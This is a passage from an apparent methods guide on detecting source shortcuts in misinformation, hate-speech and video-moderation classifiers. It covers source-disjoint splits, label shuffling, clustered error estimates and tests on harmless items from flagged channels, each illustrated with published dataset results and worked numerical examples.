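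A large drop in the score after this step would mean that the classifier had mostly been memorising. In ISOT, with the subject field already gone, removing the duplicates lowered F1 by only 0.70 points and removing the agency name lowered it by 0.49, so together these leaks account for very little of the high score.

Searching for exact copies also misses many related examples. Wu and Hooi describe rumour datasets in which many very similar posts about one event have the same label. In the brain-scan benchmark, 192 of the 201 test images that the researchers could trace to a patient came from patients who also had images in the training set.

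### Train on less, and delete the strongest words

If a classifier comes close to its best score with only a few hundred training examples, it must be using a simple and very common pattern. Verma's classifier reached an F1 of 0.680 with 135 training articles, 0.933 with 543 and 0.981 with all 27,177.

A positive result on this check doesn't always mean that the classifier relies on the source, because some legitimate tasks are also easy to learn. A spam filter, for example, may need only a few stock phrases. The result is suspicious when people find the task hard, such as judging whether a news article is true, which usually takes research. The check works best with a simple classifier trained from scratch, since a pretrained language model may learn even a difficult task from a few hundred examples.

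To test whether the pattern depends on a few giveaway words, Verma ranked single words by their weight in the classifier, deleted the top ones along with every two-word phrase containing them, and retrained. F1 fell to 0.960 without the top 100 words, and only to the 0.926 mentioned earlier without the top 1,000. This gradual decline means that many weaker cues can replace the strongest ones, so removing a short list of words would not eliminate the pattern.

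A thousand words is only about 3% of the roughly 30,000 that were common enough for the classifier to use. Legitimate evidence can also be spread over many words, as when a classifier sorts articles into sport and finance. The case against ISOT therefore depends on what the words are, and they mostly reflected the publishing habits described earlier.

### Shuffle the labels

The last quick check is to assign the labels to items at random and run everything again. The labels then have no relation to the items, so the AUC should be close to 0.5. Verma got 0.4974. A clearly higher value would suggest a fault in the test code, such as test items being included in the training set.

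Passing this check says nothing about source shortcuts, because shuffling the labels of single items destroys the link between source and label along with every other link. (Giving each website a random label, and all its articles with it, is a different test that does preserve such a link.)

### Change the topic, the date and the corpus

The checks so far draw their training and test articles from the same pool. Verma also ran three tests that change the pool. In the first, he trained the classifier on Reuters' political news and three categories of fake news, then tested it on Reuters' world news and the other three categories. In the second, he trained it on earlier articles and tested it on later ones. He compared his best word-counting classifier with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model.

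| Test articles | Share fake | Model | AUC | Average precision | F1 | F1 with 46.1% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.1% | Word-counting | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 0.9905 | 0.9905 |
| Random | 46.1% | DistilBERT | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9993 | 0.9993 |
| Later dates | 11.3% | Word-counting | 0.9993 | 0.9964 | 0.9774 | 0.9914 |
| Later dates | 11.3% | DistilBERT | 1.0000 | 0.9999 | 0.9922 | 0.9985 |
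| New topics | 11.9% | Word-counting | 0.9872 | 0.9475 | 0.8067 | 0.9427 |
| New topics | 11.9% | DistilBERT | 0.9654 | 0.8711 | 0.2592 | 0.6886 |

The fall in F1 on new topics is hard to interpret because fake articles were also much rarer there. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives the relationship:

precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR/r)

TPR is the true positive rate (also called recall), FPR is the false positive rate, and r is the ratio of positive to negative items. If positive items become rarer, r falls, which lowers precision even if TPR and FPR stay the same.

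To separate the two effects, Verma discarded real articles at random until fake ones again made up 46.1% of the new-topic test set. The last column shows the average of 20 such runs. The word-counting classifier's F1 recovered from 0.8067 to 0.9427. He concluded that most of the 18-point fall came from the changed class balance and a threshold that no longer suited it.

Williams's formula suggests a less reassuring reading. On the random test set, the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.57% of real articles. At that rate, the change in balance alone would have lowered its F1 only to about 0.97. On new topics, it wrongly flagged about 5.5% of real articles, nearly ten times the earlier rate. Neither change does much harm alone, but false alarms reduce precision far more when real articles greatly outnumber fake ones. Someone who deployed this classifier would probably face both changes at once.

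Average precision depends on class balance because it is an average of precisions, although Verma treats it as immune to these effects. It doesn't depend on a single threshold. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), which concerns a rare heart condition, warns against comparing average precision between datasets with different shares of positive items. The later-dates test set is a fairer comparison, because its share of fake articles is almost the same as in the new-topic set. Average precision was 0.9964 on later dates and 0.9475 on new topics, so about 4.9 of the 5.2 points that Verma reports seem to be a real loss.

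DistilBERT's performance dropped more than the word-counting classifier's. Its average precision on new topics averaged 0.861 over five training runs, and even its best run scored below the word-counting classifier. At its normal threshold, it flagged about 77% of the real articles. Its F1 was 0.9995 on the validation set, the articles held back from the training pool to choose the best version, so nothing during development would have revealed the problem. This is some evidence that more powerful models exploit a shortcut more fully, though it comes from one small model trained in one way.

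Testing on later items made almost no difference to either model's results, presumably because the publishers kept the same habits. This kind of test is often good practice, but it is a poor way to detect a source shortcut when the sources stay the same.

The third test used LIAR, a separate collection of political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The AUCs fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, and no model beat the 56.35% accuracy of always answering "real". Verma calls this the decisive test, which seems too strong, because a model that did judge content might also have done badly. The statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the articles. Thibault and colleagues found that more than a quarter of LIAR may be impossible to assess even with a web search, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 reached an F1 of only 50.7% on it without one. The result is good evidence that training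 on ISOT doesn't teach a general ability to recognise falsehoods, but it can't isolate the effect of the source.

A more direct test would be to hold out some sources of real news and check whether the classifier still recognised their articles as real. This isn't possible with ISOT, because all its real articles come from Reuters. Even in the new-topic test, recognising Reuters' style remained a good way to identify real articles, so the average precision of 0.9475 may still overstate how well the classifier judges content.

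### What a source-only baseline can prove

A strong source-only baseline shows that a model can get a high score on the benchmark without judging content. A classifier that also sees the content may have learned to use it, so the baseline doesn't prove that this classifier relies on the source alone.

Models trained on data with a shortcut can differ widely in how much they rely on it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained a model on only the second sentence of each pair in a popular dataset, and it got 70% right, compared with 91% for a model given both sentences. They then rewrote the first sentence in 300 pairs so that the correct answer changed. The model given both sentences mostly used the first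 one, getting between 76% and 90% right for five of the six kinds of change and 42% for the sixth. A word-counting model trained on the same data, also given both sentences, mostly ignored the first one and got only 16% right overall.

That paper's title overstates the case for models in general. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) tested models on ten datasets by replacing one part of the input with the corresponding part of another item. How much the models ignored the replaced part depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3 became more accurate when given more examples but also ignored more of its input, so higher accuracy doesn't show that a model is using its whole input.

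A low score from a source-only baseline does not rule out a shortcut either. Feng and colleagues improved a second-sentence-only model from 70.1% to 74.6% by adding the last noun of the first sentence, which exposed a pattern the original baseline could not have found. Or suppose one studio runs 300 accounts and puts the same logo on every video. A baseline that uses account numbers can't predict labels for the studio's new accounts, but a video classifier can still recognise the logo.

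Testing a particular classifier, rather than the data, requires changing the classifier's input, for example by swapping the source cue while keeping the content the same. Shao recommends accompanying any metadata baseline with the reverse test, which replaces each test item's content with another item's, keeps its other fields and label, and measures how far accuracy falls. If accuracy doesn't fall, the classifier isn't using the content. This test works best when the source has its own field, because moving a text also moves any source cues inside it.

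The result applies only to the model tested. On the same inference dataset, shuffling the first sentences made no real difference to a word-counting classifier, but it lowered the accuracy of four pretrained models by 26 to 37 points. Anyone who tested only the word-counting classifier would have wrongly concluded that the first sentence didn't matter.

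## Testing on sources the model has never seen

A random split usually puts items from the same source in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can get test items right by recognising where they came from. A source-disjoint split puts all of a source's items in either the training set or the test set. If a classifier has only learned which sources are bad, that won't help it classify items from new sources, and its score will fall toward chance.

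### Building the split

The developer first has to decide what counts as one source. For online video the obvious unit is the channel, but one owner may run several channels, and a network may share editors, templates and music across dozens. If linked channels end up in both the training and test sets, the classifier can still use their shared features as a shortcut. The safest unit is the largest one that can be identified, though this leaves fewer units to divide between the sets.

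The developer then assigns whole sources at random to training, validation and test. *TRACE* (2025), which describes a model that rates the reliability of web pages, puts 80% of its sources in training and 10% in each of the other two sets. Because some sources produce far more items than others, 10% of the sources may hold 2% of the items or 40%, so the size and class balance of each set are worth checking. *TRACE* also overstates the benefit of such a split by saying that it ensures the model learns from content. The split changes what the test measures, but the model can still do well on the training data by recognizing the source.

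One split is not enough, because the score depends heavily on which sources happen to be in the test set. Errors cluster: a classifier that misjudges one video from a channel will probably misjudge others. If ρ is the correlation between errors on two items from the same source, and each source has m items, then n test items carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 channels, 100 videos from each and a ρ of 0.3, the 2,000 videos are worth about 65. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is then about 5 percentage points instead of the 0.9 that a calculation treating the videos as independent would give. Developers should therefore repeat the whole procedure with several random assignments and report the spread of the scores as well as their mean.

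Grouped cross-validation is a more efficient way to do this. It divides the sources into, say, five groups and trains five models, each time holding out a different group for testing. Every item then gets one prediction from a model that wasn't trained on its source. The scikit-learn library provides this as GroupKFold. The method needs several sources in each class, so it wouldn't work on ISOT, where Verma held out topics instead.

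### The validation set needs the same treatment

Developers use the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. If they draw it at random from the training sources, they will favor models that use the shortcut, even if the final test uses new sources. Suppose one version of a model gets 97% right on known sources and 70% on new ones, while another gets 92% and 82%. Developers using a random validation set would keep the first version and discard the second, then discover the 70% score only in the final test.

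Kishi and colleagues compared two methods of training BERT, a pretrained language model, on three small news datasets and a much larger collection, NELA. Training on NELA's inherited labels lowered F1 on the model's own dataset by 0.7 points on average, but raised it on the other datasets by 27.0. The semi-supervised method, which ignored those labels, raised F1 on the model's own dataset by 0.7 points but often did worse on the other datasets than training on the inherited labels.

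### News sites

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Zhou and colleagues used the 2018 edition of NELA, with equal numbers of articles labelled reliable and unreliable, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They compared a simple word-based classifier with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, first on a random split and then on five splits in which no site appeared in both the training and test data.

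A third experiment used the random split again but shuffled the labels among the sites. Articles from the same site still shared a label, but the label no longer depended on reliability. A model can only do well on this task by learning which site has which label.

| Model | Input | Random split | Unseen sites (standard deviation) | Random split, shuffled site labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based | Title | 77.45% | 67.18% (4.13) | 66.29% |
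| RoBERTa | Title | 85.22% | 70.40% (4.28) | 74.37% |
| RoBERTa | Title and article | 96.94% | 80.36% (11.91) | 95.04% |

With full articles, RoBERTa did almost as well on meaningless labels as on real ones. Memorising sites was enough to achieve 96% of its improvement over guessing. With titles alone, the figure was 69%, presumably because titles contain fewer clues about the source.

This proves that the model can memorise sites, but not that the model trained on the real labels did so, because that model could also have learned something about reliability. The drop on unseen sites makes memorising a likely explanation. But a model that had only memorised sites would have scored about 50% on unseen sites, and RoBERTa averaged 80%, so it must also have learned something that carries over between sites. That could be evidence about the articles or a style that unreliable sites share.

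RoBERTa's scores varied widely across the five splits, from under 60% on the worst to over 90% on the best, with a standard deviation of 11.91. A team that ran only one split could have concluded that the problem was minor or that the classifier was nearly useless, depending on which split it ran. A rough 95% interval for the mean runs from 66% to 95%, so it isn't clear from these averages that the full article helps on unseen sites.

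Zhou and colleagues suspected that the variation depended on how closely the test sites resembled the training sites. For each test site, they divided its distance from the nearest training site with the opposite label by its distance from the nearest one with the same label. By one common measure of distance, this ratio averaged 11.59 for the ten sites that RoBERTa classified best and 5.79 for the ten it classified worst. The ratio was also higher for the best-classified sites under three other measures. The explanation is plausible, but the test is partly circular because they measured distance in RoBERTa's internal representation. Training had shaped that representation to separate the two labels, so a site that the model classifies correctly will tend to lie near training sites with the same label.

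They also tested the 2018 models on articles from each month of 2019 and found no clear relation between accuracy and how much later the articles were published. This matches the result on later ISOT articles. They still recommend splitting by date as well as by site, because a more powerful model might memorise events and a year or two is a short time.

### Hate speech by a few authors

The tweets that Waseem and Hovy collected show what happens when a class has almost no sources. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, recovered 14,949 of them and found that one user had written 96% of the racist tweets and another 44% of the sexist ones. They calculate that a rule that recognised only these two users would reach an F1 of 87%. (The shares they give put the macro F1 nearer 84%, provided that neither user posted anything harmless.)

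Arango and colleagues then re-examined two published classifiers that had reported F1 scores of 93% and 94%. Mistakes unrelated to who wrote the tweets had inflated both scores. Badjatiya and colleagues had let their model learn its word representations from the test tweets as well as the training tweets. Agrawal and Awekar had tripled the hateful tweets before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet appeared in both the training and test sets. Arango and colleagues fixed these errors before separating the users, so they could measure the effect of that separation on its own.

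| Macro F1 | As published | Errors fixed | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badjatiya and colleagues | 93.1 | 73.1 | 43.9 |
| Agrawal and Awekar | 94.5 | 79.6 | 34.9 |

The two-user rule beats both corrected classifiers, even at 84%.

The last two columns are not strictly comparable. The test on unseen users merged racist and sexist tweets into one hateful class. It also had a different class balance. The precision and recall figures imply that about 53% of the test tweets were hateful, compared with 32% of the whole dataset. Recall is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on class balance, and merging the classes should raise it. With the errors fixed, the first classifier found 64% of the racist tweets and 48% of the sexist ones, and the second found 81% and 77%. On unseen users, the first found 15% of the hateful tweets, and the second, which flagged almost nothing, found 3.5%.

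Even testing on unseen users reveals little about how well a classifier detects racist tweets. One user wrote 96% of them, and Arango and colleagues kept at least 85% of each class in training, so that user was always in the training set and at most 4% of the racist tweets were left for testing. No way of splitting the data can measure how well a classifier recognises racism in general if nearly all the examples come from one person.

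To improve the dataset, the researchers limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from a second collection. In cross-validation that kept each user's tweets together in either the training or the test set, the two classifiers then had macro F1 scores of 78.4 and 75.8. These scores could be inflated, because the second collection supplied about half of the hateful tweets and none of the harmless ones. A classifier could therefore gain by recognising the collection, and separating users does not prevent this. On a third dataset, which contained no tweets from either collection, the classifiers still improved, but much less. Macro F1 rose from 47.5 to 51.6 for one and from 47.2 to 54.1 for the other.

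### Shared events and shared sources

Items can also resemble each other because they concern the same event. Wu and Hooi studied three sets of rumours from Twitter. In two of them, Twitter15 and Twitter16, each post takes the label of its event, which is true, false, unverified or not a rumour. Twitter15 has 80 posts about the death of the actor Paul Walker, all labelled true, and 78 of them contain his name. If these posts are split randomly between training and test sets, a model can label almost all of the test posts correctly just by associating "paul walker" with the label true.

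When Wu and Hooi split the data so that no event appeared in both the training and test sets, the best accuracy on Twitter16 fell from 90.2% to 44.3%, with a similar drop on Twitter15. On PHEME, whose posts were labelled one by one, it fell from 69.2% to 43.4%. These drops are evidence that rumour detectors rely on the event. People sometimes cite the Twitter drops of over 40 points as evidence of reliance on the source, but the split did not separate the accounts that published the posts.

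Wu and Hooi looked at sources in a separate test. Twitter15 and Twitter16 merge several older collections, some of which contribute to only one class. A simple classifier that used only how many replies and reposts each post had received, and over how long, got 55.6% right on unseen events in Twitter16, better than any of the eight published models they had tested. On PHEME, a single collection, it got 26.9%, close to guessing. Posts from different collections clearly differ in these features, although Wu and Hooi say that the existing models didn't use them.

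Their own method adds a summary of everything the account has posted, and it beat the best earlier model by 19.0 points on Twitter15 and 20.6 on Twitter16. They present this as evidence that the method generalizes to new events. But they also show that most accounts in Twitter15 have posts that nearly all carry the same label, and their split allows posts from one account to appear in both the training and test sets. Some of the gain could therefore come from a source shortcut, which a split by event can't detect.

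When a dataset covers multiple events and sources, holding out some of each from training makes it possible to separate the effect of a new source from that of a new event. The test items then fall into four groups: known source and known event, known source and new event, new source and known event, and both new. If accuracy falls mainly when the source is new, the source is the more likely problem.

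### Whether current models still drop

The largest recent test on news publishers is by Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*. They cleaned the NELA collections from 2017 to 2022, masked publishers' references to themselves and kept 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect ones, was 0.48 on publishers seen in training and 0.37 on unseen ones.

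This loss is smaller than the one Zhou and colleagues found, possibly because most of DeBERTa's weights were fixed during training, which left it less capacity to memorise publishers, and because the training data were more varied. When Verhoeven and colleagues kept only the largest publisher in each category, which still left hundreds of thousands of articles, the average loss grew from 0.1 to 0.5. Even among publishers seen in training, a tenfold increase in a publisher's training articles nearly doubled the odds that the model would classify that publisher's other articles correctly.

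Some drops look dramatic only because a model has given the same answer to everything. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2026) reports that a text-only propaganda detector fell from an F1 of 88.54 on a random split to 0.0 on unseen sources. Its accuracy on the random split was 79.45%. If 79.45% of the test articles are propaganda, a model that always answers "propaganda" gets exactly that accuracy and an F1 of 88.55. On unseen sources, the detector apparently switched to always answering "reliable". It had learned nothing in either case, so the drop doesn't reflect a lost ability. The paper's proposed method reached 79.45% accuracy on unseen sources, which is also no better than a constant answer.

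A model that gives nearly every article the same label can also be informative. Kishi and colleagues found that BERT trained on ISOT scored an F1 of 0.999 there, but 0.354 and 0.224 on two other news datasets. The first low score, at 54.8% accuracy, is what a model gets by putting every article in one class, and the second is very close to that. About three quarters of the second dataset is real news, and the model labelled only 28.5% of the articles correctly, so it must have labelled most of the real ones fake. A model would behave this way if it had learned that anything not from Reuters is fake. The new datasets also differ in subject and in how people labelled them, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the source, but neither of those differences would by itself make a model label nearly every article fake.

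*GenVidBench* (Ni, Yan and colleagues, 2026) separates two things that detectors of AI-generated video might recognise: the system that generated a clip and the prompt or image it started from. The paper calls the prompt or image the "source", so the word doesn't mean a channel here. A detector tested on clips from the same generator it had trained on got at least 96.9% right. On clips that other generators had made from the same prompts or images, it averaged 62% for one group of generators and 68% for the other. When the prompts or images were also new, it averaged 57% and 61%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came with the change of generator.

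Ni and colleagues then trained eleven detectors on one group and tested them on the other. Accuracy ranged from 60% to 85%. One detector had an accuracy of 65% but an AUC of 0.967, so it usually ranked generated clips above real ones, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Both measures should be reported, because accuracy alone would suggest that the detector had learned nothing general, and AUC alone would hide the errors that users would see. Even the high AUC may not reflect good detection, because the frame rate difference that Cakiroglu and colleagues found in this benchmark exists in both the training and test sets, and a detector could still rely on it.

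### Interpreting the result

New sources bring new subjects, formats and vocabulary, any of which can lower the score of a classifier that judges only content. Verhoeven and colleagues found that unseen topics lowered their model's score almost as much as unseen publishers did, with the MCC falling from 0.46 to 0.38.

One way to estimate the drop that unfamiliar material alone causes is to run the same kind of test on a label that the source hardly predicts. In *FrenchNews-7*, Sobhy (2026) trained a French language model to assign articles to one of seven newspaper sections, such as sport or politics. Nearly every outlet publishes in nearly every section, so knowing the outlet helps little. Macro F1 fell from 0.847 on a random split to 0.799 on four new outlets. Part of this small drop may come from a different mix of sections in the test set and from differences in how outlets file economic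 news. If a classifier loses 15 or 20 points on new sources but only 5 on a control label from the same items, that suggests unfamiliar material isn't the main cause of the larger drop.

A small drop can be just as misleading, because the shortcut keeps working if the new sources closely resemble the old ones. When Verhoeven and colleagues held out the smallest publishers, MCC fell by about 0.1, but when they held out every right-leaning publisher, it fell from 0.56 to 0.19. Zhou and colleagues expect newly created unreliable sites to differ from older ones, which would put performance in practice near the bottom of the range they measured. It therefore helps to hold out whole types of source in some splits, such as every channel in one genre.

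Pretrained models are harder to test on unseen sources, because a source missing from the training set may still have appeared in their pretraining data. Verhoeven and colleagues tried two reasoning models from 2025 without training them on the dataset. The better one reached an MCC of 0.52 on a sample where their own trained model got 0.41, but its written reasoning often referred to what it had already learned about the reliability of publishers and people. Today's models can recognize far more sources, and some can name the author of an unsigned text. A fair test needs sources that appeared after the model's training data ended or are too obscure for it to have learned about.

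The test is also limited when items inherit their labels from their source. In the news experiments above, each article from an unseen site is still labelled with that site's rating. A model that recognises the general look of a disreputable website and calls everything on it unreliable would score very well while misjudging every accurate article there. A source-disjoint split tests whether a classifier can work without knowledge of particular sources, but testing whether it judges content requires labels for the items themselves.

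In use, most items may come from sources that the classifier already knows. A random split can then predict overall accuracy better than a source-disjoint test, so both scores are worth reporting. Neither score measures how the classifier treats harmless videos from a flagged channel that it saw hundreds of times in training. These are the videos that a classifier relying on the source is most likely to get wrong, and a source-disjoint test excludes them.

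## Testing on content that does not match its source's record

To find out how a source shortcut affects decisions about sources the classifier already knows, a developer has to keep the source and choose items whose content contradicts its record. These are harmless items from flagged sources and violating items from sources with a clean record.

Suppose a classifier adds a score for the content to a score for the source and flags any video whose total is above zero. A harmless cooking video gets −2 for its content. If it comes from a channel the classifier has never seen, the source adds nothing and the video passes. If it comes from a flagged channel with hundreds of training videos, the source might add 2.5, which brings the total to 0.5, and the classifier flags the video. A source-disjoint test includes only the first case, so it would miss this error. A random split includes the second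 case, but the source score also helps the classifier catch the channel's violating videos, and these successes can hide the errors in the average.

Developers should test classifiers on harmless videos from flagged channels to see how often the shortcut causes false alarms, which the source gap measures, and on violating videos from trusted channels to see how often it causes misses. Both tests are needed because raising the threshold can shrink the source gap while letting through more violating videos from trusted channels.

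### How common non-matching items are

Flagged sources often publish many harmless items. *YouNICon* (Liaw, Huang and colleagues, 2023) sampled 2,200 videos from 1,912 YouTube channels that an earlier project had tagged "conspiracy". Three crowdworkers judged each video from its title, description, tags and the start of its transcript. The majority found a conspiracy theory in 436 of the 2,184 videos with a usable result, or 20%. Giving every video its channel's tag would therefore have mislabelled about 80% of them. In the data of Baly and colleagues, by contrast, only 3.11% of articles departed from their outlet's political label, so the share has to be measured for each kind of label. The crowdworkers agreed only moderately, so the 20% is approximate, but most of the videos would still be harmless if the true figure were twice as high.

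The same data suggest that the task is hard when all the videos come from flagged channels. A language model that Liaw and colleagues trained on these labels classified 74% of its test videos correctly, while labeling every video "not conspiracy" would have been correct for about 80%.

*False memories to fake news* (2026), a review of how academics use the word "misinformation", criticises social media studies that count every post linking to an unreliable website as misinformation. This method also misses false posts that don't link to one of those sites.

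Violating items from trusted sources are harder to find. If one in 200 videos from trusted channels breaks the rules, reviewers would have to watch about 10,000 to find 50. Taking candidates from the classifier's own flags would leave out exactly the videos that it misses. User reports are one alternative. *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (Srba, Pecher and colleagues, 2022) describes another for text. The researchers collected about 317,000 medical articles from 207 reliable and unreliable sites, and some 3,500 claims that fact-checkers had already rated. For pairs of articles and claims, they recorded whether the article contained the claim and whether it supported or contradicted it. Separating support from contradiction matters because a good medical site often repeats a false claim to refute it. A developer could use this method to search trusted sites for articles that support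 debunked claims. Such articles may be easier to classify than falsehoods nobody has checked yet, so recall measured on them is probably a little too high.

### Running the test

The developer first draws a random sample of unlabelled videos from flagged channels that appear in the training data. The sample must exclude any video used in training, including re-uploads and close copies. Videos that moderators have already judged are a poor substitute, even if they were held out of training. A complaint or something similar usually drew attention to them, so the harmless ones look more suspicious than the channel's ordinary videos. It is better to spread the sample across many channels, with a few videos from each. The developer should leave out channels that have changed hands, since their record reflects a previous owner's videos.

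Reviewers then judge each video without knowing its source, because people take shortcuts too. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 people the same news comments with different labels about who had written them. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy. On a five-point scale of logical accuracy, people rated these flawed comments 2.40 on average with no label, but 3.35 when they were labeled as written by a human. The labels made little difference to ratings of the sound comments. If a channel's good reputation has a similar effect, reviewers who know the source will overlook violations in trusted channels. The labels described a type of author, not a particular one with a track record, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

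To hide a video's source from reviewers, the developer should delete the source's name and blur logos. The developer should also hide the classifier's decision and mix in videos from other channels, so that reviewers can't assume every video is suspect. Reviewers will still recognise some channels by their voices and faces. They can note when this happens, and the developer can check whether the result holds without those videos.

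A language model can serve as an extra reviewer if the source is hidden from it too. Nahar and colleagues found that three recent models rated comments much the same regardless of how they were labelled, but the labels did not name anyone. *MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo each video's channel information along with its transcript and sample frames, so the model's classifications can't count as blind judgements.

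Reviewers' training matters as well. In the same study, crowdworkers and trained students labeled 19,422 YouTube videos as harmful or harmless. The crowdworkers' answers had an AUC of 0.52 when measured against the students' labels, hardly better than chance. The crowdworkers also agreed little with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A non-matching test that relied on reviewers like these would mostly measure the reviewers' mistakes.

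For each harmless video from a flagged channel, the developer next looks for a harmless one from another channel with the same topic, format, length and date. Reviewers need to judge these videos in the same way. News is fairly easy to match because outlets cover the same events. Zhou and colleagues counted more than 100 articles from over 60 sources about a single trade agreement in two days of October 2018. Video may require looser matches, such as two ten-minute phone reviews from the same month.

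Matching videos on the classifier's own score or internal representation would be a mistake. If the classifier has a source shortcut, it already gives high scores to harmless videos from flagged channels, so their closest matches from other channels would be unusually suspicious videos. The matching would remove the gap that the test is supposed to measure.

The result also depends on which channels are used for comparison. Using channels with a clean record in the training data measures the full difference between a bad reputation and a good one, while using channels the classifier has never seen measures the effect of a bad record compared with no record at all.

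Finally, the developer compares how often the classifier flags each group of harmless videos at the current threshold. The AUC, which measures how well the score separates the two groups, is also useful. It should be close to 0.5 if the source makes no difference. A higher value means that the classifier tends to give harmless videos from flagged channels higher scores, even if few of them cross the threshold.

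### A worked example

Suppose a developer draws 200 unlabelled videos from 20 flagged channels, and the classifier flags 120 of the videos. Reviewers find that 30 of the 200 violate policy and 170 are harmless. The developer then matches the 170 harmless videos with 170 harmless videos from other channels.

| Videos | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating, from flagged channels | 30 | 27 | 90.0% |
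| Harmless, from flagged channels | 170 | 93 | 54.7% |
| Harmless, from other channels | 170 | 10 | 5.9% |

The source gap is 54.7 − 5.9 = 48.8 percentage points. The classifier is about nine times as likely to flag a harmless video if it comes from a flagged channel.

If every video were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.547 × 0.453/170 + 0.059 × 0.941/170) ≈ 0.042

This gives a 95% interval of about 40 to 57 points, but errors cluster by channel here too. With an average of 8.5 harmless videos per flagged channel, the interval widens to about 34 to 64 points if errors within a channel have a correlation of 0.3 and the comparison videos cluster similarly.

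In practice nobody knows this correlation in advance, so the developer resamples whole channels. A program draws 20 channels at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the gap using all the harmless videos from those channels and the matched videos. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If several matched videos come from the same channel, the program should resample the matched videos by channel too. With only five or six flagged channels, even this method tends to give an interval that is too narrow.

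The rate for each channel is also useful. If three channels account for most of the 93 false alarms, the classifier may be reacting to something specific, such as a logo. A gap of similar size in all 20 channels would suggest a more general cause.

A few mistakes by the reviewers would not change the result much. If ten of the 170 "harmless" videos were really violating and the classifier had correctly flagged nine of them, the false positive rate in the flagged channels would be 84 out of 160, or 52.5%, instead of 54.7%.

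Suppose reviewers find 40 violating videos from trusted channels and the classifier flags 18 of them. It catches 45% of violations in trusted channels and 90% in flagged channels, a difference of 45 percentage points. With so few videos, the confidence interval for this difference runs from roughly 26 to 64 points, even before accounting for the similarity of videos from the same channel.

### What happens without the review

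The review is the most laborious part of the test, so the developer may be tempted to skip it. They could assume that all 200 videos are harmless, because nobody has labelled them as violating, or that all 200 are violating, because they come from flagged channels. The next table shows the scores that each assumption would produce for this classifier, a perfect classifier and a rule that flags everything from these channels.

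| Classifier | Flagged, of 200 | False positive rate if all are assumed harmless | Recall if all are assumed violating | True false positive rate | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one tested | 120 | 60% | 60% | 54.7% | 90% |
| Perfect | 30 | 15% | 15% | 0% | 100% |
| Flags everything | 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the developer assumes that all 200 are harmless, the 27 violations that the classifier caught count as false positives, and the source gap looks like 54.1 points instead of 48.8. The same assumption gives the perfect classifier a false positive rate of 15% in these channels and zero elsewhere, so it appears to have a source gap of 15 points when it has none. Trying to remove that gap would make the classifier miss real violations.

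Assuming that all 200 videos are violating distorts the results more. The classifier then appears to miss 80 violations, although 77 of those 80 videos are harmless. No false alarms can be counted, so the results no longer show the source gap. The rule that flags everything gets the best score and the perfect classifier gets the worst, so using this score to choose between models would select for the shortcut.

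### Undisclosed sponsored posts

Unlabelled items can include many positives, as posts by social-media influencers show. American rules require influencers to disclose when a brand has paid for a post, for example with the hashtag #ad. A post without this disclosure may be organic (unpaid) or a hidden advertisement. In *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, Ershov, He and Seiler (2025) tried to estimate how many are hidden. They collected over 100 million Twitter posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned any of 268 brands. Only 773,393 of them carried a disclosure.

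No reliable sample of hidden advertisements existed, so the researchers built their training set on two assumptions. They assumed that disclosed and undisclosed advertisements use the same language, and used disclosed posts as positive examples. They also assumed that most posts without a disclosure are organic, so that the most common phrases in those posts are typical of organic ones. A post became a negative example if it contained at least one of the 20 most common two-word phrases from posts without a disclosure, such as "customer service", and none of the 20 most common from disclosed posts, such as "use code". The researchers deleted these phrases before training because the classifier could otherwise have learned the selection rule.

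On posts that they had held out, the classifier caught 89.2% of the sponsored ones and wrongly flagged 8.2% of the organic ones. It then flagged 24.0% of the remaining 97 million posts. That figure includes false alarms and leaves out misses, but a simple formula can correct for both. If p is the true share of sponsored posts, t the share of sponsored posts that the classifier flags and f the share of organic posts that it flags, the total share flagged is tp + f(1 − p). Solving for p gives

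p = (share flagged − f) / (t − f) = (0.240 − 0.082) / (0.892 − 0.082) ≈ 0.195

This comes to about 19 million hidden advertisements. By this estimate, 96% of all sponsored posts in the data had no disclosure.

Ershov and colleagues could not test their two assumptions directly, so they looked for indirect evidence. When ChatGPT chose the training labels instead, the estimate was 97.4%. Posts with a higher predicted chance of sponsorship also tended to be more positive about the brand, as one would expect of paid posts. The classifier rated positive posts that repeated the same wording, which may come from a brand's script, as more likely to be sponsored than unique ones. It also classified the vast majority of a separate set of tweets about Brexit as organic. Untrained crowdworkers did less well, with 34% failing to identify disclosed advertisements as sponsored after the researchers removed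 the hashtags.

These checks are good evidence that the classifier recognises commercial language, but they can't show that someone paid for a particular post, because an enthusiastic customer may write much like an advertiser. The 8.2% false positive rate is also probably too low for ordinary posts, because it comes from posts chosen for their typically organic phrases. If the true rate were 20%, the formula would give about 5.6 million hidden advertisements, and the undisclosed share would fall to 88%. At a true rate of 24%, the estimated number of hidden advertisements would be zero.

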